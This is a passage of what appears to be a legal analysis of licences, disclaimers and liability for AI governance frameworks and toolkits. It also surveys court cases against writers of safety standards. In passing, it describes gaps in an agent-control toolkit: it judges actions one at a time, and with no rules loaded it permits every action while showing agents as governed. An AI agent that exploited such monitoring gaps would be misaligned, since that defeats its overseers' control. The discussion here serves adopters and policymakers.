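The researchers propose rewriting the Apache licence for models. Their version would attach the use policy as an exhibit, so that the permission and the restrictions belong to one agreement. It would replace software terms such as "Source" and "Object" with "Model" and "Output", and the copyright notice with the model card. It would also set rules for using a model's output to train other models, and add a section on training data and prompts. The permission would cover other rights as well as copyright, because copyright may not protect model weights. The Llama 4 licence already does this by covering Meta's "intellectual property or other rights".

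This would remove the conflict between the documents and give publishers a standard text in place of each company's custom licence. But the result would be close to OpenRAIL and, like it, would not count as open source. Companies choose Apache largely because developers and their lawyers know it and don't have to check for restrictions, and Meta's choice for Muse Glimmer suggests that this familiarity matters a lot. A publisher that wants to attract developers therefore has little reason to adopt a revised version without that advantage.

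Chae and colleagues accept that publishers will find it hard to enforce any licence in court, so they suggest measures that don't depend on lawsuits. Hosting platforms could make people acknowledge a model's safety information before downloading it, and remove models repeatedly linked to misuse. Requiring acknowledgement might be more useful than rewriting the licence, because it would give adopters actual notice of the policy and leave a record that they had received it. A clinic that had clicked past a warning about medical use would find it harder to blame the publisher, and its patient would have better evidence against it. The researchers don't know whether any of these measures would reduce misuse, and suggest comparing misuse rates between well-documented and poorly documented models.

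## What published AI governance frameworks say about their own misuse

Chae and colleagues want downloaders to acknowledge safety information. A governance framework consists almost entirely of such information, but anyone can read one on the web and act on it without acknowledging anything. Publishers usually want as many organisations as possible to use their frameworks, so they forbid very little. Adopters who misapply a framework therefore seldom break a rule. More often, they stop partway through, keep using an old edition or overstate the results.

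Several free publications show how publishers deal with misuse of their work. NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework* is a voluntary guide for any organisation. The AI Verify Foundation, a subsidiary of Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority, publishes AI Verify, which combines a testing framework with software that runs some of the tests. The Fintech Open Source Foundation (FINOS) publishes an AI Governance Framework for financial firms. OWASP, a software security non-profit, publishes the Top 10 for LLM Applications, a ranked list of the worst security risks in products that use large language models.

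The fifth is Microsoft's Agent Governance Toolkit, software for controlling AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to take actions such as sending emails or changing a database. The toolkit checks each action against the adopter's rules before the agent can carry it out. Microsoft announced it in *Introducing the Agent Governance Toolkit* (April 2026).

### The licences and disclaimers

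FINOS and OWASP use Creative Commons licences that require anyone who shares the material to credit the source. OWASP's licence also requires anyone who publishes an adaptation to release it on the same terms.

| Publication | Licence | Disclaimer | Statement about safety or compliance |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST framework | US copyright doesn't cover federal works, so Americans need none | Naming a commercial product doesn't imply endorsement | "intended for voluntary use" |
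| AI Verify Foundation toolkit | Apache 2.0 | Apache's "as is" clause | "does not guarantee that any AI system tested will be free from risks" |
| FINOS framework | Creative Commons Attribution 4.0 | The licence's own "as-is" clause | None in the licence |
| OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications | Creative Commons Attribution-ShareAlike 4.0 | "OWASP cannot guarantee the validity of the information found here" | Readers who need specific advice should ask a professional |
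| Microsoft toolkit | MIT | MIT's "as is" clause | Not a "Turnkey compliance solution" |

The notice at the front of NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (2023) is the narrowest of these disclaimers, since it covers only the companies and products the document mentions. NIST has less need of a broad disclaimer because the Federal Tort Claims Act, which lets people sue the US government for negligence, excludes claims over policy choices and misrepresentation. An adopter who sued NIST over bad advice would probably lose before a court considered the disclaimer.

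The AI Verify Foundation comes closest to telling adopters how much a good test result means. It declines to guarantee that a tested system is free of risk or bias, or "completely safe", and says that its toolkit doesn't define ethical standards. Companies therefore decide for themselves what score is good enough, and one that claims to have "passed" may have set its own pass mark.

FINOS's *ai governance framework* (2024) is published under the Creative Commons Attribution licence, which excludes the publisher's liability "to You", even for negligence. Like Apache's clause, this exclusion applies to a bank that uses the framework but not to the bank's customers.

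OWASP's disclaimer is the longest, but it fits the Top 10 badly. The *General Disclaimer* is for a website that anyone can edit, and warns that someone may recently have "changed, vandalized or altered" any article. OWASP (2026), however, presents the latest Top 10 as the work of hundreds of AI security experts and an essential resource for securing AI. The disclaimer also refers to "this site", but the Top 10 now has its own site, so an adopter could dispute whether the disclaimer covers the list.

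The *Disclaimer* from FSI Agent Governance Solutions, a smaller project that publishes sample controls for AI agents in financial firms, has the plainest wording on compliance. It warns that the samples "Do not guarantee regulatory compliance" and that nobody should treat them as the sole basis for a compliance decision. Any of the five could easily add these two warnings.

### Guidance that helps an adopter avoid the mistake

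Disclaimers mostly help the publisher after something has gone wrong. They do little for adopters, who probably already knew that a free checklist comes with no guarantee. Some other passages in the same publications are more useful because they would change what a careful adopter does.

A statement of scope is the best way for a framework to warn against misuse. The tests in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Toolkit* cover the fairness, explainability and robustness of "traditional" machine-learning models that classify things or predict numbers, using most kinds of tabular and image data. A company with a chatbot can learn from one line that these tests weren't designed for its product. FINOS limits its framework to financial services. OWASP limits its list to security, so a chatbot that deals with all ten OWASP risks may still give biased or false answers.

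NIST's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Management Framework* (Tabassi, 2023) is deliberately not specific to any sector or use. This makes it useful to both hospitals and lenders, but it also means that neither can be plainly outside its scope, and nobody can identify a limit that a careless adopter exceeded.

Some publishers make it easier than others to tell that a version is outdated. OWASP puts the year in the title, so readers of the 2026 edition, released on 3 August, can see how old it is. NIST's website has a notice that version 1.0 is being revised, but the notice doesn't appear on copies kept elsewhere, such as the one hosted by the website ComplexDiscovery or the one saved by the lender in the first section. The version history in AI Verify Foundation's *AI Verify Testing Framework* shows that the risks of generative AI were added only on 29 May 2025. A company still using the 2023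 release might not know that it predates this change.

Other products also continue to refer to old versions of these frameworks. Gitpedia's *Agent governance toolkit*, a copy of the introduction to Microsoft's software, cites the 2025 edition of OWASP's list and advertises "full" alignment with version 1.0 of NIST's framework. When NIST finishes its revision, that version will be superseded.

Instructions for tailoring a framework can prevent misuse, but they can also provide an excuse for it. Tabassi expects organisations to apply NIST's framework "in varying degrees and capacities", which is sensible for a small charity that can't do everything a bank does. But a lender that skipped bias testing could quote the same phrase in its defence. Microsoft gives more specific instructions. It suggests starting with the policy engine (the part that checks actions against rules), adding identity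 checks once several agents work together, and adding reliability tools as the system grows.

Warnings against adopting only part of a framework are harder to find. Microsoft advertises that the toolkit addresses all ten risks on another OWASP list, the Top 10 for Agentic Applications. But its own mapping assigns different risks to different packages. The identity system covers agents that misuse someone's identity, and circuit breakers, which cut off a failing component, cover failures that spread. A company that installs only the policy engine can't honestly claim to address all ten risks. According to the introduction on Gitpedia, most teams never go beyond policy enforcement and logging.

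The AI Verify Foundation addresses the related risk that companies leave out results they dislike. Under its *AI Verify Sample Report*, a report counts as an AI Verify Report only if it comes from the toolkit, follows the testing framework and remains unmodified. This rule stops a company from deleting a bad page and keeping the name, but not from testing the wrong model.

Several publishers also invite corrections. OWASP takes them through GitHub, where anyone can report a problem or propose a change. FINOS has a mailing list, public records on GitHub and meetings every two weeks. Microsoft asks readers of its limitations page to report any it has missed, and credits outside critics with finding three of those already listed.

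People can use these channels to report problems to the publisher, but the publisher may not know who has a copy and so can't easily send out a correction. Once the publisher knows from a report that a test misses a dangerous fault, it is in much the same position as the developer who read the nurse's email and did nothing.

### Microsoft's warnings and its compliance grade

Microsoft's *Known Limitations & Design Boundaries* goes much further than the other publishers' warnings. Most of its twelve sections describe a weakness, usually with an example of what could go wrong. The toolkit judges actions one at a time, so an agent allowed to read a customer database and send messages could post the customer list in a public channel without breaking a rule. The audit log records what an agent attempted and whether the toolkit allowed it, but not whether the action worked. The toolkit also has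 no information about physical space, so it could allow a robot to move to where a person is standing.

The weakness most relevant to misapplication appears when an adopter installs the toolkit but forgets to load any rules. The toolkit then allows every action while its dashboard shows the agent as "governed". For real deployments, Microsoft recommends a strict mode that blocks anything the rules don't expressly allow. It also provides a command that detects missing rules and is working on a startup warning.

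Microsoft advises against allowing actions by default in production, but an adopter who starts with the introduction may never see that advice. In the copy on Gitpedia, the first example rule file allows any action its rules don't mention, even though it is named "production-policy". It does block deletions and require approval for emails.

Microsoft's *Agent Governance*, a page for people installing the toolkit, also shows how a few lines of code produce a "compliance grade" from A to F, a coverage percentage and a badge to display. Microsoft's limitations page says not to treat the toolkit as a complete compliance solution, but a customer who sees an A on a supplier's website has no reason to look for that page.

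The MIT disclaimer would probably protect Microsoft against an adopter who relied on the grade. However, under New York's provision on excluding warranties, a seller can't use a disclaimer to cancel a definite factual promise. The introduction's slogan, "Ship agents to production without losing sleep", is ordinary sales talk, but a claim to cover ten risks out of ten is specific enough to test. The adopter would still have to persuade a court that a free download counts as a sale.

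In a claim by an injured third party, the limitations page could help either side, like the model card in the clinic's case. It would show that Microsoft had warned adopters about the permissive default, and also that Microsoft knew about it and kept it.

### Copying a text and following a method

Someone who follows a framework may never need its licence, because a copyright licence gives permission to copy, adapt or distribute a work. Copyright protects an author's explanation of a method but not the method itself. The U.S. Supreme Court established this rule in *Baker v. Selden* (1879). Charles Selden had written a book explaining a bookkeeping system, with blank forms for using it, and his widow sued Baker for selling similar forms. The Court held that copyright in the book did not give a monopoly on the system. Congress later put the rule into the Copyright Act, which denies protection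 to any "procedure, process, system, method of operation".

Suppose a bank's risk officer reads the FINOS framework online and follows it to review the bank's chatbot. The officer has copied nothing that requires permission, so the bank doesn't need the framework's Creative Commons licence, which expressly imposes no conditions on uses that are lawful without it. If the review misses a serious fault and the bank blames FINOS, FINOS can't easily argue that the bank accepted the licence's limit on liability.

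If the officer pastes the framework into the bank's own manual, however, the bank needs permission, and that permission comes with the disclaimer. Here too, it is doubtful whether an unsigned licence can bind anyone to a disclaimer. It is odd that the bank should lose rights by copying the text into a manual, when the text would have been just as helpful or harmful to it on FINOS's website.

An American adopter needs no permission to copy or follow NIST's framework. Running a software toolkit does require permission, because nobody can run it without copying it. But the person who runs a toolkit isn't always the person who relies on it. In its FAQ, the AI Verify Foundation welcomes firms that sell testing and advice. When a consultant uses its toolkit on a client's model, the consultant holds the Apache licence, and the client may have read only the report.

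OWASP goes further and tells readers that they have no agreement of any kind with it, only a "limited license to copy". It adds that this licence creates no "extracontractual liability", meaning liability outside contract, such as for negligence. A licence to copy wouldn't create a duty of care anyway, so this statement doesn't rule out liability. Such duties come from the general law, which applies whether or not OWASP agrees to it.

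A disclaimer that isn't part of a contract is only a notice, but it can still defeat a claim. In the English case *Hedley Byrne v Heller* (1963), an advertising agency asked a bank whether a client of the agency could pay its debts. The bank gave an encouraging reply, marked "without responsibility". The client collapsed and the agency lost money. The House of Lords accepted that a careless adviser can owe a duty to someone who relies on the advice, even without a contract, but held that the bank owed none because of its disclaimer. The developers' barrister used similar reasoning about the MIT licence in *Tulip Trading*.

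A framework's disclaimer could work in this way against a bank whose officer had read it. It would be less convincing against an employee who knew the framework only from a colleague's slides, and would do little against someone with a physical injury. British publishers acting in the course of a business are also subject to the Unfair Contract Terms Act, which restricts notices as well as contracts.

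The lack of a contract also weakens publishers' position. FINOS couldn't sue a bank for applying only half of its framework, because the bank never promised to apply all of it.

### A chatbot with a false certificate

Suppose a software company sells clinics a chatbot that answers patients' questions. The product also contains a small model that predicts, from a table of past bookings, which patients will miss their appointments. The company downloads AI Verify and runs its technical tests on the booking model, which is the kind they suit, and gets good results. The company also completes the framework's process checks, which cover whether an organisation has the right procedures in place and don't examine the chatbot's answers.

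The company then deletes the pages of the report that describe what it tested, and advertises the chatbot as "AI Verify certified for medical advice". A clinic in Ireland buys the chatbot and mentions the certificate in a leaflet for patients. A woman who takes the blood thinner warfarin asks the chatbot whether she can take ibuprofen for a sore back. It tells her she can. She takes it and spends a week in hospital with internal bleeding.

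| From | To | Message |
|---|---|---|
| AI Verify Foundation | Anyone who reads its pages | The technical tests are for traditional models, good results don't guarantee safety, and an altered report isn't an AI Verify Report |
| Company | Clinic | The chatbot has a certificate for medical advice |
| Clinic | Patient | The clinic's certified assistant can answer questions about medicines |
| AI Verify Foundation | Patient | Nothing |

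Nobody had certified the company or its model. The company had used free software on its own computers to test a model that never talks to patients, and none of the tests covered medicines. But the Foundation's FAQ also describes an accreditation that firms must renew after 12 months, and a clinic that had heard of this accreditation might assume the company held it.

The company is in the worst position. It made a false statement of fact to win a sale, so the clinic can sue it for misrepresentation and probably for breach of contract. The patient can sue it for negligence, since it promoted the chatbot for a dangerous use it had never tested. The Apache disclaimer protects the people who wrote the toolkit, not the company.

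The clinic may also be liable to the patient. A court would ask what a reasonable clinic does before it lets software answer questions about drugs, and one obvious step is to ask for the full report and read what it covers. If the clinic did ask and received the doctored version, it has a better defence and a stronger claim against the company. The clinic's leaflet is a separate problem because it repeated the false claim of approval to patients, and the European Union's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive bans traders from falsely telling consumers that a public or private body has approved a product.

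The patient would struggle to sue the Foundation because it didn't test the chatbot or vouch for it, had published what the tests cover, and released a toolkit that worked properly. The disclaimer isn't an obstacle, since it doesn't bind her. An organisation is easier to blame if it writes a standard that others rely on, or inspects a product and puts its mark on it. Courts have heard several such claims about swimming pools, tyres and blood banks.

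Suppose instead that a rival had sent the Foundation the advertisement six months before the patient's injury. The Foundation might still owe her nothing, because English judges such as Falk have been reluctant to require anyone to protect strangers from a third party's wrongdoing. But the Apache licence lets others use the publisher's trade names only to describe where the work came from. The Foundation could have threatened to sue over the use of its name, under trade mark law or the older rules against passing off goods as connected with someone else.

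When an adopter only follows a framework's method, the publisher can control only the use of its name. OWASP's guidelines for using its name and logo are the clearest. They require a signed agreement, and even then nobody may use either in a way that suggests OWASP endorses a company or product. The rules can't stop a firm from truthfully reporting that it checked its product against the OWASP list, because trade mark law generally allows firms to describe their work.

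Trade mark law protects the owner of the name, who has to notice the misuse and pay for lawyers. It helps the patient only if the publisher acts before the clinic buys the chatbot. After that, she has to seek compensation from the company and the clinic. If the company has closed, it depends on whether the clinic's insurance covers advice from a chatbot.

### Would free guidance dry up?

Publishers' best defence is that nobody would write free guidance if they were liable for other people's mistakes. Gomulkiewicz made this argument about programmers, and it applies at least as well to the volunteers who attend FINOS meetings, because they don't get a product out of it and they work for banks, which attract lawsuits. More than 240 organisations helped NIST write its framework over 18 months, and some would surely have stayed away if taking part could have got them sued.

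The Linux Foundation's *Navigating the Agentic AI Guardrails* praises the FINOS framework as a way of sharing the "undifferentiated heavy lifting" of AI, which includes safety frameworks and formats for reporting to regulators. Every firm needs these, and none gains an advantage from having its own. If the shared version disappeared, large banks would write their own and small lenders would probably go without.

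No one knows how many contributors would leave, as Judge Rutledge pointed out when charities made a similar prediction. Microsoft probably wouldn't, because its free toolkit brings in paying customers. The launch announcement recommends Microsoft's own cloud service, Azure, as the quickest way to put the toolkit to use.

Critics say that publishers gain credibility without accepting accountability for it. Prem AI makes a version of this criticism when it complains of an "accountability crisis" in permissive code licences. The criticism is in one way stronger for governance frameworks, because an adopter often wants the publisher's reputation as much as the advice. A lender can write its own checklist, but one from NIST will impress regulators and customers more.

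The publications also gain authority from one another. OWASP maps its 2026 list to NIST's framework. Microsoft maps its toolkit to OWASP, NIST and the European Union's AI Act, and the AI Verify Foundation describes its framework as consistent with those of the European Union and the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy countries. Each mapping is usually one publisher's own reading of another's document, but a buyer who sees several respected names on a product may assume that several organisations have checked it. OECD's *Catalogue of Tools & Metrics for Trustworthy AI* notes that the OWASP list imposes no certification requirements, so there is no OWASP certificate for a product to hold. Some US legislation now rewards companies for following NIST's framework, which makes an unfounded claim to follow it more valuable.

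FINOS hopes AI compliance will become "codified, automatable, and shared across the industry". That would save a lot of duplicated work, but it would also produce more grades and badges that people can display without understanding them.

The defence is convincing when the adopter invents the claim, as the chatbot company did. Making the AI Verify Foundation pay for that lie would punish it for publishing tests without improving them. The defence is much weaker when the publisher supplies the grade. Microsoft chose to call its mark a "compliance grade". It could call it a coverage score instead and print the toolkit's main limitations beside every result, and no volunteer would stop contributing because of those changes.

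Microsoft also wants to hand the toolkit to a foundation so that no single company controls it. This would answer the complaint that one supplier is writing the rules for everyone. But someone harmed by a fault in a later version might then be suing a non-profit with a small budget instead of Microsoft, which would still be selling the cloud service the toolkit runs on.

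## Swimming pools, tyres and blood banks: lawsuits against the writers of standards

In 1991 Shawn Meneely, who was 16, dived off a diving board into a private swimming pool in Washington State. He hit the slope up to the shallow end, broke his neck and was paralysed below it. A label on the board gave the type of pool it suited, as defined by the National Spa and Pool Institute, a trade association of pool manufacturers and retailers. Meneely sued several companies and the institute, which hadn't built or sold any part of the pool. By the time of the trial, the institute was the only defendant left. The jury put his damages at $11 million and held the institute responsible for 60% of them, or $6.6 million.

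In *Meneely v. S.R. Smith, Inc* (2000), the Washington Court of Appeals held that a trade association owes consumers a duty of care when it sets safety standards, learns that one of them is dangerous, and neither changes it nor warns anyone. The association had appealed on the ground that it owed no duty to a consumer so remote from its work. Organisations that publish AI frameworks also usually have no dealings with the people their adopters harm, so American lawsuits over standards are the nearest thing to precedent for them.

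### What the pool institute knew

The institute had published voluntary safety standards since 1959. They sorted pools into types by size and set out which diving equipment suited each type. A Type II pool had to be at least 7 feet 6 inches deep at its deepest point, and the standards allowed the kind of board that Meneely used.

At the institute's 1971 convention, Merle Dowd, one of its officials, reported that lawyers had begun asking who wrote the standards and why, and predicted that "they're going to want to look at the standards makers".

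In 1973 the institute hired a research firm, Arthur D. Little, to test dives. The firm concluded in June 1974 that in a pool of any practical depth, the water alone might not slow divers enough before they reached the bottom. An institute committee reasoned that since few divers got hurt, most must be steering upwards with their hands and arms. The institute left the standard unchanged and published a brochure teaching people to steer up. In 1982 a consulting engineer advised the institute to ban such boards from Type II pools, but it did not.

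The pool where Meneely was hurt didn't quite match the standard. It was three inches deeper than a Type II pool had to be, but its slope was steeper and reached the shallow part three feet sooner. The contractor who dug it in 1965 hadn't used the institute's dimensions, and the dealer who replaced the board in 1974 hadn't measured the pool. The institute argued that its standard therefore hadn't caused the injury. Meneely's experts replied that the slopes matched at the point where he hit his head, and the jury sided with him. On this reasoning, an adopter's departure from a standard excuses the standard's writer only if the departure affected the injury.

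The court based the duty on a Washington rule that anyone who volunteers to rescue or warn a person must take reasonable care. In an earlier case, cabin owners alleged that an avalanche expert had told a state employee about the danger to them. The employee let the expert believe that the owners would be warned, then gave their estate agent the impression that there was no danger. The owners could sue the state because the employee's involvement had left them worse off.

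The appeals court thought the institute had done something similar. It published the industry's only comprehensive safety standards, and several building codes had adopted parts of them. Manufacturers printed the standards in catalogues and on boards. A company that stopped recommending its boards for Type II pools would have lost business to its competitors. By writing rules that the industry relied on, the institute had volunteered to protect divers and had protected them carelessly.

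Two national associations told the court that liability would discourage safety research and make products more dangerous overall. The court replied that its ruling was narrow, because the institute had commissioned the study that revealed the danger and had then kept the standard. A trade association might still decide it is safer not to commission studies, but that wouldn't be a reliable defence, because the court also faulted the institute for what it should have known.

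### Section 324A of the Restatement

The trial judge had also relied on section 324A of the Restatement (Second) of Torts. The Restatement is a summary of American injury law by the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and scholars. Courts can adopt or ignore the Restatement's sections. Washington's courts hadn't adopted section 324A, and the appeals court saw no need to decide whether they should. The California Supreme Court has long recognised it, and courts in Alabama and New Jersey have applied it to the pool institute.

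Under section 324A, a claimant must prove four things:

1. The defendant undertook to provide a service to someone else, whether for payment or free.
2. The defendant should have recognised that the service was necessary to protect a third person or that person's property.
3. The defendant failed to take reasonable care.
4. The third person suffered physical harm as a result.

The claimant must also prove at least one of these links between the carelessness and the harm:

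- The carelessness increased the risk.
- The defendant had taken over a duty that the recipient of the service owed to the third person.
- The recipient or the third person relied on the service.

In the pool cases, the service was writing standards, the recipients were manufacturers and installers, and the third persons were divers. The rule covers free services, so a publisher isn't exempt because it charged nothing. It also requires physical harm, which rules out claims like those of the refused loan applicants.

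Courts have disagreed most about the three links. In *Meyers v. Donnatacci* (1987), a guest at a barbecue dived into the shallow end of a pool. He said that the pool institute knew such dives broke people's necks and had done too little about it. The New Jersey Superior Court held that the institute hadn't increased the risk, because diving into shallow water was dangerous before the institute existed, and leaving an existing danger in place didn't count as increasing it.

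A 1994 California case involved an association of plumbing officials that kept a list of approved pipes. Building inspectors wouldn't accept pipes that weren't on the list. The association found that one manufacturer was using recycled material and making its pipes too thin, but still listed them. The court held that the association had arguably taken on the local building officials' duty to protect consumers.

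The injured person doesn't have to be the one who relied on the standard. *King v. National Spa and Pool Institute*, decided by the Alabama Supreme Court in 1990, concerned Kenneth Halpern, who broke his neck diving into his own pool and died some months later. He had never heard of the institute's standards, but the court held that it would be enough if the company that built or installed the pool had relied on them.

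### A tyre on the wrong rim

The case closest to misapplication is *Beasock v. Dioguardi Enterprises* (1985), which the New Jersey court described in its ruling. A man was fatally injured while inflating a tyre mounted by mistake on a rim of the wrong size. A trade association had published guidelines, agreed by its members, on which tyres fitted which rims. His family's claim against the association failed in a New York court. The association couldn't control the manufacturer, didn't require anyone to use the guidelines and didn't check whether they did.

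The court based its decision on control, but the facts also suggest a simpler reason. Whoever mounted the tyre had departed from guidelines that existed to prevent exactly this mistake. The lender in the first section, which skipped the bias tests on its checklist, is in much the same position.

A year later, in *Howard v. Poseidon Pools, Inc* (1986), another New York trial court dismissed a claim against the pool institute by Brent Howard, who had dived into an above-ground pool four feet deep. Among other claims, Howard's lawyers argued that the institute had misled the public about the danger, but they didn't allege that he had relied on anything it published. The judge also thought that a member of the general public was too remote to bring such a claim. Earlier cases had allowed it only for people in a small, identifiable group, such as the partners in a business who would see its accounts.

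The strict product liability claim failed too. Strict liability makes sense for manufacturers because they can insure against accidents and recover the cost through higher prices, but the institute didn't sell pools. The negligence claim failed because the institute couldn't control the manufacturers. An appeals court upheld the dismissal in *Howard v. Poseidon Pools, Inc.*, agreeing that the institute had no duty to warn Howard.

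The Alabama court rejected the argument about control. It accepted that nobody had required the institute to write standards and that following them was voluntary. But the institute had promised in the foreword to study "the needs of the consumer" and update the standards at least every three years. It named safety as a basic consideration, wanted a permanent label on every pool and printed a compliance date on the cover. Since it meant to influence how companies built pools, it could foresee that a careless standard might hurt someone. The decision sent the case back to the lower court, so it didn't establish that the institute had been careless.

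### One blood bank association, two results

In August 1984 William Snyder had heart surgery in New Jersey and received blood platelets from a donor with HIV. That December a baby boy, called N.N.V. in court papers, had heart surgery in San Diego and contracted HIV the same way. Both sued the American Association of Blood Banks, which set standards for its members. Snyder won $405,000, 30% of his $1.35 million in damages. N.N.V. lost his case against the association without a trial.

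Blood banks had no direct test for HIV in 1984. At a meeting in January 1983, the US Centers for Disease Control had discussed testing donated blood instead for an antibody that people carry after hepatitis B, a disease common in the groups most at risk of AIDS. It had also discussed asking donors directly whether they belonged to those groups. The association didn't recommend either measure.

The New Jersey Supreme Court's *Snyder v. American Association of Blood Banks* (1996) emphasised the association's power. Almost every blood bank in the country belonged to it. It inspected members every year and accredited only those that followed its standards, and the state health department accepted those inspections in place of its own. The executive director of the bank that supplied Snyder's blood called the standards "basically the Bible of the blood center". He and the medical director testified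 that the bank would have used a screening test if the association had recommended one.

The court also refused to treat the association like a government agency or a charity. No statute had created it, the public had no say in its decisions, and its members had a large financial interest in how the industry was regulated. Justice Garibaldi dissented, arguing that an organisation doing a regulator's work should be liable only if it acted in bad faith.

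In *N.N.V. v. American Assn. of Blood Banks* (1999), the California Court of Appeal accepted that people might have foreseen that blood could transmit AIDS. It asked the narrower question of whether anyone in December 1984 could reasonably have foreseen that the proposed precautions would reduce the risk. One expert estimated that the hepatitis test would have prevented about 21% of cases caused by transfusions. But a San Francisco study had found no useful correlation between the test results and AIDS rates, and some doctors feared that offering the test would attract infected people who wanted to find out their status. No federal health agency had recommended the test.

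N.N.V. also lacked the kind of testimony that had helped Snyder, and no evidence showed that the questions or the test would have excluded the donor. N.N.V.'s lawyers also argued that the association should have encouraged patients' relatives to donate blood for them, but the San Diego blood bank already allowed this, despite the association's advice against it. The majority added that setting standards differs from inspecting and approving a product, which the plumbing association had done. A partial dissent in *N.N.V. v. American Ass'n of Blood Banks* pointed out that the association promised the "highest standards of care for patients and donors" and would have found a duty under section 324A unless public policy required an exception.

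California's question is a fairer test of what a standards body could have done, because a body can know about a danger without knowing which precaution will work. The question's weakness is that an organisation can benefit from a scientific dispute it helps to prolong. Donald Francis, a former proponent of testing, testified that blood bankers had tried to stall and sidetrack the Centers for Disease Control.

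### What decided the cases

| Case | Did the danger come from following the standard? | Could the standards body enforce it? | Did the body know of the danger? | Duty of care? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tyre on the wrong rim (New York, 1985) | No | No | Not the deciding point | No |
| Dive into four feet of water (New York, 1986) | No | No | Not the deciding point | No |
| Dive into the shallow end (New Jersey, 1987) | No | Only by expelling members | Not enough to foresee this injury | No |
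| Halpern's pool (Alabama, 1990) | Yes | No | The harm was foreseeable | Yes |
| Snyder's transfusion (New Jersey, 1996) | Yes | Largely, through accreditation | Yes, or it should have | Yes |
| N.N.V.'s transfusion (California, 1999) | Unclear | Partly, through accreditation | It knew of the risk, but experts disagreed about the remedy | No |
| Meneely's pool (Washington, 2000) | Yes, nearly | No, but companies had little choice | Yes | Yes |

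Defendants won the early cases because they lacked control over those using their standards, but not every court still requires control. The law firm Reed Smith (2000) asked whether a trade association should face negligence claims when its members adopt a standard voluntarily. The Alabama and Washington courts thought it could. The Washington court looked at commercial pressure instead of formal powers, which is more realistic because a company that is free to ignore a standard can still lose its customers if it does.

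**Knowledge** was the strongest factor in the Washington case, although courts can read the same evidence differently. The New Jersey judge in the shallow-end case found the 1974 report on diving "extremely technical and inconclusive", but in Meneely's case the same report was proof that the institute knew of the danger. This may be because the report was about boards and deep water, which made it much more relevant to Meneely's dive.

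Reliance matters for both duty and causation. Snyder could show that his blood bank would have followed better advice, whereas N.N.V.'s blood bank had already ignored some of the advice it received.

A stated aim of protecting the public helped in Alabama, but it can't be enough on its own, because the blood bank association had the same aim in both of its cases.

The first column of the table separates the results better than any of these. In all three cases where the court found a duty, the danger came from something the standard allowed or the association advised. None of the courts found a duty towards someone injured because the standard was ignored. Seven cases from five states are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern fits the ordinary idea that advisers are responsible for the advice they give.

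### Breast implants in Europe

The best-known similar case in Europe involved a certifier. The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) secretly filled breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. The German testing company TÜV Rheinland had approved PIP's quality system, and European law required that approval before PIP could sell the implants. Between 1998 and 2008, TÜV Rheinland visited PIP eight times, always with advance notice, and never inspected the implants or the company's business records.

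In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (2017), the European Court of Justice held that a certifier has no general duty to make surprise visits or test products, but must act when it has evidence that a product may break the rules. National law decides whether patients can claim damages. Germany's highest civil court rejected Schmitt's claim, while a Paris appeals court held in 2021 that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. TÜV Rheinland's position is closer to the plumbing association's than to the pool institute's, because it had checked one manufacturer and its approval had legal effect.

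### What a standard proves against an adopter

An adopter is much more likely than a publisher to end up in court over a standard, and the standard then becomes evidence. *An Initial Assessment of Standards in Technology Tort Litigation* (Hurwitz and Lu, 2026) examines how courts use that evidence. Hurwitz and Lu searched the legal database Westlaw for phrases such as "industry standard" near "liability", read the results, and kept 107 cases with relevant discussion of standards. The cases cover products from ladders and forklifts to cars.

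Complying with a standard almost never settles whether a defendant is liable, and failing to comply is rarely enough by itself to establish liability. Courts usually let the jury consider a standard alongside the other evidence. The idea goes back to the *T.J. Hooper* case of 1932, in which two tugboats lost their barges in a storm because they had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios then, but the court held the owners liable because a whole industry can be slow to adopt a sensible precaution.

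Hurwitz and Lu don't claim that the 107 cases are complete or representative, and the sample is too small for detailed statistics. It consists mainly of reported decisions, so it omits many disputes that settled. They used ChatGPT to look for patterns in their case summaries and to draft the main sections, which Hurwitz then revised. One footnote in the published article still merges two cases into one citation, so readers should check individual cases before relying on them. The main finding is more reliable because it agrees with long-established negligence law and with the Alabama court's separate statement of the same rule.

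If the lender skipped half of the checklist, that would be evidence of carelessness, but the applicants would still have to show that a reasonable lender would have done the missing tests. Completing every item wouldn't guarantee that the lender won, because the applicants could argue that the checklist was too weak or didn't address the problem that caused their refusals. The lender would also need to show what it did, because a framework like NIST's describes a process for managing risk and has no passing score.

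Three other patterns in the survey affect misapplication:

- **A standard has to address the right person.** In one case, the maker of a hammer wanted to show the jury a safety standard for using hammers, to argue that the injured man had misused it. The court refused, because jurors might think that a voluntary standard bound him. A publisher that blames an adopter for ignoring a voluntary framework could meet the same objection.
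- **The date matters.** One court held that a standard published in 1975 couldn't by itself prove what an industry knew in 1974. Another let an expert use a later standard to show that a safer design had been possible. NIST's 2024 profile for generative AI would therefore be poor evidence of what a lender should have known in 2023, but it might help to show that a test was feasible.
- **A false claim of compliance creates its own liability.** In a case about a company that promoted its products as meeting a standard without testing them, the court allowed expert evidence on that point. The software company that advertised a false AI Verify certificate would face the same problem.

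Legislatures can give compliance more weight. A Michigan statute once protected the makers of federally approved drugs almost completely, and some recent AI laws offer a defence to companies that follow a recognised framework. Without such a law, an adopter can cite its compliance with a framework in its defence, but compliance alone doesn't protect it from liability.

### Would the writer of an AI framework owe a duty?

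No court is known to have ruled on whether the publisher of an AI governance framework owes a duty to people its adopters injure, so everything in this part is inference from the older cases. A ruling may take some time. Hurwitz and Lu point out that companies have settled prominent AI lawsuits early, including one over a teenager's death after conversations with a Character.AI chatbot, before higher courts could clarify the law.

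Suppose a non-profit publishes a free framework for medical triage tools, advising that a tool can run overnight without a nurse if it catches 90% of urgent messages in testing. Most clinics follow this advice, and software companies print "meets the 90% standard" on their products. The non-profit then pays for a study, which finds that tools meeting the standard often miss heart attacks in women. It leaves the 90% threshold unchanged and publishes a leaflet advising patients to describe their symptoms clearly. One of these tools then marks a woman's message as routine, and she has a heart attack overnight.

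Her case closely resembles Meneely's. The clinic did what the framework recommended, companies relied on the framework, the non-profit that published it knew about the danger, and her injury is physical. A court in Washington or Alabama might well find a duty. An older New York decision would weigh against one, because the non-profit had no power over the clinic. In California the non-profit could argue that experts disagreed about which precaution would work better, but that argument would be weak if its own study had recommended a nurse.

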